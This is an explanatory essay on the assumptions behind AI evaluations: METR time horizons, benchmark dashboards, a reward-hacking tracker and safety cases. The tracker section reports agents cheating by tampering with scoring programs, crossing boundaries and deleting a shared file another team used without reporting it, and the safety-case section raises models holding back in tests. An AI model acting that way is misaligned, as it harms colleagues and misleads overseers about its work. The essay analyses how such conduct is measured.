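METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures what they can do by how long a person would need to do the same work. This unit is familiar to everyone, whereas a benchmark score of 80% means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates became one of the best-known charts in AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the chart helped start the campaign for slower AI development.

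### From timed tasks to one number

METR begins by timing people. For most of 2026 it used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

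Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. If *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and β is the slope of the curve, then

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β.

When the task is as long as the horizon, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. The larger β is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

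horizon at *p* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. At a success rate of 80%, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* is 1/4, and (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or 1.2 hours.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

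These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't count on a second attempt to fix a failure on one such task.

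### What readers leave out

The time horizon measures tasks by the human labour they require. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, listed common misreadings of it, including that it shows how long an AI system can work on its own. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model might take three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12.

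The time horizon also doesn't apply to work in general. It depends on the tasks used to measure it, as a clinical score depends on the patients used to develop it, and METR's tasks are not typical of most jobs. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes. Kwa estimates that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

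Even in software, the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

The figures are also much less precise than they look. METR's first published horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa could not tell whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

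A manager also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than 12 hours to a model with a 12-hour time horizon. According to Kwa, some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives this model a 98% horizon of just over a minute. That figure is only illustrative, because METR has far too few tasks to measure such high success rates. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 varied tasks at every length to measure a 99% success rate.

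Public discussion leaves out most of these conditions. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that METR had found AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus looked at social media posts about the original study and found none that considered whether a result about software might not hold elsewhere. METR's chart does not measure jobs or the chance of a catastrophe, but The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite it as evidence that human-level AI is close, worriers who cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

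METR states the conditions openly. On its page, it answers "No" to the question of whether an 8-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". But according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople have endlessly posted screenshots of the chart on X. Many people know the chart from these screenshots, which leave out METR's questions and answers.

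### How far the analysis moves one horizon

Even a reader who knows these assumptions must rely on METR's fitted curve. In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined for METR how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. METR had just found that its software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

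Barry then tried other reasonable methods. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Some of the figures marked "about" are calculated from Barry's percentages.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9h | over 2h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8h 20m | about 1h 35m |
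| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 50m |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

The second row is peculiar because giving the model credit for tasks it had failed made its 50% horizon shorter. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so if a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on harder tasks and reaches 50% later, so occasional failures on easy tasks can add hours to a strong model's horizon. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% sooner.

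Using one slope for all models reduces this problem. It also gave the best predictions for groups of tasks that Barry left out when fitting the curve, so there is a good case that 8 hours 20 minutes is a better estimate than the 12 hours on the chart.

About 85% of the tasks are private, meaning that METR has not published their instructions or solutions. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a few code-optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, although the drop resembles the effect of leaked answers on SWE-bench Verified. Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

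The correction for task lengths is the least certain. Barry estimated that 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which makes the best models look better than they are. Nobody can remove these errors, so correcting for them means guessing what the results would have been without them.

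All these estimates for Opus 4.6 are within METR's confidence interval. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of them, and that it often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

### Equal steps on the chart

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with data on 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

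The spline was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are equal steps on METR's chart, since both are tenfold increases, but the first adds much less difficulty. The error mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

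Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability at these tasks without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability with a slightly wrong unit on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between ability and human time should stay straight for tasks longer than METR's, so a future month-long horizon could be a much bigger or smaller step than it looks.

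Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, and that without this nobody can say how fast AI is improving. The objection is sound against "twice as good every seven months", but weaker against the narrower claim that the tasks models complete half the time are getting twice as long, because hours have a natural scale.

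### Why the doubling time is steadier

Kwa's main defence of the chart is that it was meant to show the long-run trend, not the horizon of any one model. METR most needed to estimate the trend's slope, which was one doubling every six or seven months, and roughly when it would reach month-long tasks.

If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are all wrong by the same factor, every time horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change. A horizon that appears to have grown from 1 hour to 16 may really have grown from 2 hours to 32, which is still four doublings.

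*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published in late November, reanalyzes METR's estimates. METR treats the human time for each task as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

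An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in sixteen months, doubling every four months. If METR gave the long tasks to faster workers, the people who did the short tasks might need 32 hours for the 16-hour ones. Measured at their speed, the horizon would have doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks, as Barry suspects METR has done, would instead make progress look too fast.

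Changing the tasks has already changed the estimated trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. With these changes, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means that horizons grow about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so the faster growth estimate depends partly on experts' guesses about how long the others would take.

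### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for these tasks, and METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached about a working week. This is not strictly comparable with the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6, because the set of tasks has changed.

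METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few kinds of task, but they matter because developers train models heavily on work that a program can check, and METR's earlier results came entirely from such work.

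The headline of Faisal's article leaves out the 50% success rate but keeps the most important qualification, that AI "still fails the judgment test".

### Which assumptions are material

Some critics reject the chart altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. METR concedes much of this. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Whether these faults matter depends on what someone uses the chart for.

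Suppose a manager reads that a model has a 12-hour horizon and gives it the department's routine one-hour jobs to do unchecked. The manager has assumed that the jobs resemble METR's tasks, but they don't if they involve clients, old files or office politics. The model's horizon on such jobs could be many times shorter. The assumption is material because a manager who knew this would at least have someone check the work. The choice of curve or tasks can also be material. If a laboratory had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 10 hours, Opus 4.6 would have needed them under METR's standard method, but not if the estimate had used either the same slope for all models or only private tasks.

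For the trend, most of the same errors are not material. Consider a government that wants to know when models will be able to do tasks of a month, or 167 working hours. From a working week of 40 hours, that is about two more doublings, or just over seven months at the latest pace. If every horizon is really ten times too long, it takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds a year. A government that needs five years to set up a regulator should start now in either case. (Kwa's note gave 2030 as the date from the original trend, which now looks late.)

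The government also assumes that AI improves at messier work at the same rate. METR found similar growth in other fields, though from different starting points. In a reply to readers on Transformer, Witkin argues that this is weak support because the other benchmarks have the same faults: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train specifically for them. That seems right, since benchmarks with the same bias can give similar results that are all wrong about ordinary work.

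Data from inside AI companies could settle the question, and the first figures are discouraging for anyone who relies on the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with OpenAI's own data on real research work. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must have been about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours was converted from an index that combines many other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

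Some of the gap may also come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the invented model with the 12-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to 7 minutes. But impossible requests cannot explain why the gap is growing, because as long as their share and the slope stay the same, the 80% horizon still doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the government could get the wrong date from the trend on METR's tasks even if that trend is accurate.

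Even on METR's own tasks, the trend so far does not establish how time horizons will grow. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves that matched the data about equally well but then diverged sharply. Over a single year this has mattered little. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and judges it far too low, because Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. Even if the best models now have a time horizon of 40 hours, that is less than one doubling above the forecast. Over longer periods the choice of curve matters a great deal. Kwa points to a well-known forecasting model in which changing one assumption about how growth accelerates can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

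## Evaluation dashboards: assumptions hidden by comparison and averaging

METR itself tests the models on its chart. Most people, however, compare models on an evaluation dashboard, a page that shows AI test results side by side, often with a combined index. Those results can come from many testers. Putting two scores in one column implies that the testers used the same tasks, prompts and settings, gave each model the same number of attempts, and marked the answers in the same way. If they did not, differences in testing may explain most of the gap between the scores.

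### One model, two scores

LLaMA 65B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the general knowledge test MMLU. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation harnesses, the programs that give a model a benchmark's questions and score its answers.

Harnesses can mark a multiple-choice question in several ways. One might take the letter, A to D, to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another might compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. The first method can select B while the second selects C, perhaps because the text of C is a common phrase. If a dashboard mixed scores from such harnesses, a model with a score of 55 could look much better or much worse than LLaMA 65B, depending on which LLaMA score the dashboard used.

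Even a simple calculation can cause trouble. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error ÷ number of units).

The units can be words or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Batzner and colleagues report both versions for two models on the same text.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
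| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Each model's total error is the same in both columns. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word, because Llama splits the text into more tokens and so spreads its error over more units. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Someone who compared the original Llama's per-token perplexity of 5.47 with a compressed copy's per-word perplexity of 8.79 might conclude that compression had done serious damage, even if the copy's predictions were identical.

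Using the same harness doesn't guarantee the same test either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, the Stanford collection, and compared the results with the official records answer by answer. On one benchmark, the same instructions selected different examples because the data-loading software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official record contained only blank answers from a model called Pythia, which scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia answered and scored low but above zero. Some differences were harmless, such as those on a test of factual recall, where about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

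Agents' scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, replacing the CORE-Agent scaffold with Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus model and lowered that of another. A company choosing between these two models would need results from the scaffold it planned to use.

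### The Evaluation Cards audit

Every Eval Ever is also a public database, where contributors record who ran each test, with what settings, and how they scored it. It keeps conflicting results, including both of LLaMA 65B's scores. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used this database to find out how often published results come with enough information to compare them. Their audit covered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They first matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one scoring method.

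Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues looked for only two: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The length limit can matter a great deal, because a model that reasons at length may hit the limit before it reaches its answer. For agents, they also looked for settings such as limits on the test, and found none in any entry.

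Testers may have described a missing setting in a paper, but if nobody copied it into the database, a person reading the dashboard still doesn't see it. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party, so there was no second score to check them against. Relying on the developer alone was more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

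The 181 groups do not show that half of all published scores are unreliable, because they are a tiny part of the audit and organisations probably chose popular models and benchmarks to retest. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had a gap above 5%, probably because most of those parties had no measure in common.

Chance also accounts for some of the gaps, and the fixed 5% threshold doesn't account for this. Imagine a benchmark of 100 questions on which a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and always gets the same result on the other 60. If two organisations each test the model once with identical settings, their scores will differ by more than five points about 22% of the time. Even so, many gaps between two tests of one model are larger than the three-point lead a buyer might rely on when comparing models tested by different organisations.

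Dashboards can also mislead by leaving results out. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) re-examined 43 machine-learning papers and found 3,568 results, of which earlier researchers had taken 295 for leaderboards, which list only the best ones. Of the full set, 1,919 were for baselines, existing methods that researchers test for comparison, so most of the omitted results were not hidden failures. But another 840 were for variations on the papers' own methods, and picking the best variation inflates a score. If a team tries ten versions that are all really 70% accurate, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best result will average about 73%. A rival method that is really 72% accurate but was tested only once would usually look worse.

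### Averages and weakest scores

Many dashboards add a combined score because ten separate columns don't produce a single ranking. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. Its mean of 0.79 looks respectable despite the low score for factual accuracy. Averaging assumes that fluency can make up for factual errors. In a service that answers patients' questions, fluent errors may be worse than clumsy ones, because patients are more likely to believe them.

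Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a set of ten tests, first by their mean score and then by their weakest score. No model made the top five in both rankings, and one model moved 21 places. On a second leaderboard, with 22 models and five tests, the two rankings shared four of their top five models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on a set of difficult maths problems.

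The result for HELM Lite is less striking than it seems. One of its tests scores translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. Good translations can use different words, so even they usually score far below 1. Gilda and Gilda report that this was the lowest-scoring test on HELM Lite, at 0.26. Ranking these models by their lowest score may therefore be nearly the same as ranking them by translation alone.

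An invented comparison shows the problem.

| Model | Maths | Translation (BLEU) | Mean | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Model B has the higher minimum score because it is slightly better at translation. But if 0.30 is about the best BLEU score that any model achieves, it makes sense to divide the translation scores by 0.30. This gives 0.83 for A and 0.90 for B. The minimum scores are then 0.83 for A and 0.60 for B, which puts A well ahead. Comparing minimum scores is meaningful only if a given score, such as 0.5, is equally bad on every test. Means have a similar weakness, since a test on which all models score between 0.2 and 0.3 hardly affects how their averages compare.

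The minimum also penalises models that take more tests, because another result can lower it but never raise it. Measurement error tends to lower it too. If a model's true score is 70% on each of ten tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, its lowest result will average about 65%. The minimum may also reflect a skill the user doesn't need, such as French for someone who wants a model only for writing Python.

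Gilda and Gilda, who also want scores to carry expiry dates, anticipate the objection that the minimum is too harsh. They recommend it as the default for safety-critical uses, but mainly want dashboards to disclose how they combine scores. A compromise is to sort a model's scores and give more weight to the worse ones. With weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from best to worst, the model in their example gets

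0.1 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.71.

They suggest deciding how harsh to be by asking whether one failure makes another success worthless. A coherent falsehood is still false, so coherence should not make up for poor factual accuracy. But good English remains useful to English speakers even if the model's Spanish is poor. The advice is sensible, but it requires a dashboard's makers to know what each visitor wants to use the model for.

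A combined index can still reveal a general improvement that no single test establishes. If ten tests each have an independent standard error of 3 points, their mean has a standard error of about 1 point. The safetywashing study also found that models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on others. An index such as the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but it cannot replace the individual results when a particular weakness would rule a model out.

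Even individual results need fuller labels than they usually get. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to Artificial Analysis's results on MATH-500, which contains 500 of those problems. A score on the full set would be for a different test, even if a dashboard listed both under "MATH".

### How often agents cheat

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker avoids several of these problems because one organisation runs every test. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents engage in reward hacking, which means cheating to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing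 a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, whose task was to free space in file storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
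| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% as the share of scenarios in which it cheated, but cheating in even one of the 25 would be 4%. The average weights every scenario equally, whether the agent deleted a colleague's file or just exploited a loophole in the scoring.

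This rate is not a general measure of safety. Google's newest models cheated more often than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic but were among the strongest against prompt injection, as Faisal notes. Averaging the two benchmarks could make a model that cheats look similar to one that outsiders can easily hijack, although these models need different precautions.

Rates from different organisations are harder to compare. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026). Claude Opus 5 has the same rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but this is no evidence that the two models cheat equally often. AISI used only cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any attempt to go outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules. It also treats its rates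 as lower bounds, because the AI model that looked for cheating may have missed some.

Testers usually rely on people or AI judges to detect cheating, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead builds known loopholes into tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. As with the detector for harmful messages, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, an agent that never cheated would have a higher measured cheating rate than GPT-6.2 Astra.

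### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

The rate of about 4% is five times the rate of 0.8%. Suppose Gray Swan had run each model 250 times, ten times in each scenario. Then 0.8% would be 2 cheating runs and 4% would be 10. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.1% to 2.9% for the first model and 1.9% to 7.2% for the second. A gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time between two models that were equally likely to cheat. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but a dashboard with 20 models has 190 pairs, so a few such gaps would appear by chance.

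Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, however. An agent that finds a loophole once will probably find it again. In an extreme case, the second model cheats in all ten runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, which gives a rate of 4%. The first model cheats in two of its ten runs of that scenario and in no others, which gives 0.8%. If Gray Swan had left that scenario out, both rates would be zero.

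Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation).

A correlation of 0 means that, once the overall rate is known, one run of a scenario doesn't help predict the next, and 1 means that every run of a scenario has the same result. The table uses 0.5.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective runs |
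|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 45 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 48 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |

Running the same 25 scenarios ten times as often barely helps, while doubling the number of scenarios doubles the effective number of runs. With only 45 effective runs, the gap between 0.8% and 4% is about the size of its own standard error, so it is weak evidence that one model cheats less than the other. (Extra runs do help someone who wants to know only how a model behaves in these 25 scenarios.)

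The real tracker may do better than this. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of roughly that width. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% lies just below that interval, but it also has a margin of error. The evidence that both models cheat less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is much stronger, because no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 40 points. A company can therefore use the dashboard with some confidence to find a model that cheats less than 10% of the time, but not yet to find the one that cheats least.

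Gray Swan also publishes results for each of the 11 environments where the scenarios take place. If a company wants an agent to tidy its shared files, a model's record in a similar environment is more relevant than its overall rate. But each environment has only two or three scenarios on average, so that record is even less certain.

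## Safety cases: assumptions that a conclusion rests on

A dashboard can show how often a model cheats, but its readers must decide whether the model is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and says that engineers should keep one up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

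A safety case is supposed to include its assumptions in writing, so they should be harder to lose than those behind a risk score. But people can still quote its conclusion, such as "the risk is low", without the argument.

### Claims, evidence and arguments

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its template from claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. The top claim, for example that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, is too broad to test. A safety case therefore breaks this claim into narrower ones until it reaches one that evidence, such as a test score, can support directly.

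A safety case can divide a claim into parts, with a separate claim for each kind of attack. This assumes that the list of attacks is complete. It can also replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, a developer might show that a model failed a set of exercises in finding security flaws, rather than argue directly that it is bad at finding them in real software. This assumes that the exercises resemble finding flaws in real software. The template attaches each of these assumptions to the argument as a "side-claim". It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

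Anyone who reads the whole case can therefore see where it might fail. Two older cases show what can happen when an executive reads only the top claim.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. No American commercial reactor had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so there were no accidents to count. Rasmussen proposed to trace the chains of component failures that could lead to an accident and combine their probabilities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, this proposal persuaded Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, but he still wondered whether they dared to attempt it yet.

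The work took three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it ended, a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over. A table in the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives an American's yearly chance of dying as 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning, and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear plants.

The table gives no margin of error for the last figure. According to notes under the summary's charts, the probabilities of nuclear accidents could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of four. A footnote explains that the charts count only people who would die soon after an accident, because there were no comparable figures on later deaths from other kinds of accident. The summary discusses cancer separately.

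The error margins in the notes were too small to change the comparison with lightning. If both errors were as large as the notes allowed, and both made the risk look too small, the true figure would be 20 times higher, or 1 in 250 million. That is still far below the 1 in 2 million for lightning. But in 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the margins were, in general, greatly understated.

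One reason was that common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems, were hard to estimate. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But if one pump failure in ten is caused by something that stops both, such as a flood, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

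In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its own 1975 press release had repeated the figure of 1 in 5 billion. Lewis told the commission that the summary did not summarise the report, and that it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks. The NRC told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have the study, and to include it whenever they distributed the study again.

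Lewis's group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it called the study a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accidents available. The NRC still supported wider use of such analysis, though it trusted the study's rankings more than its probabilities. Its staff could use the estimates to compare designs, as long as they considered the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

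### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's verdict that the safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had many errors and missed the key dangers.

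Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. They had in effect started from the conclusion. A careful reader of the Reactor Safety Study could have found much of what its summary played down, but someone who read every page of the Nimrod case would still not have learned about dangers that the people who wrote it had missed.

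*Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls the result "paper safety" and proposes renaming such documents "risk cases". The new name might encourage authors to look for hazards rather than for proof that there are none, but a hurried team could fill in a risk case just as carelessly.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that her paper gives too much space to Nimrod, and that published data, such as those from the North Sea oil and gas industry, do not support her criticism. Britain's Ministry of Defence still considers safety cases best practice, partly because they centre on a risk assessment.

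Wilkinson is right that one disaster is weak evidence of how well a method usually works. But an industry's accident record also depends on its equipment, inspections and training, so a good record doesn't show how much the safety cases contributed. *Safety Cases* (2020) treats it as an open question how far, and in what circumstances, safety cases achieve what people need from them.

### An inability argument

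The template by Goemans and colleagues contains an inability argument, which is an argument that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument that a model has not crossed any of several "red lines" for dangerous abilities, but does not claim that such an argument would be sufficient.

The main example in the template is a person with some technical knowledge but no security training, who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The full version has dozens of claims and pieces of evidence, but the argument comes down to roughly five premises:

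1. The model scored below a threshold in the tests.
2. The testers drew out its full ability.
3. The test tasks cover the threat.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. Deployment adds nothing that would make the model more dangerous than it was in the tests.

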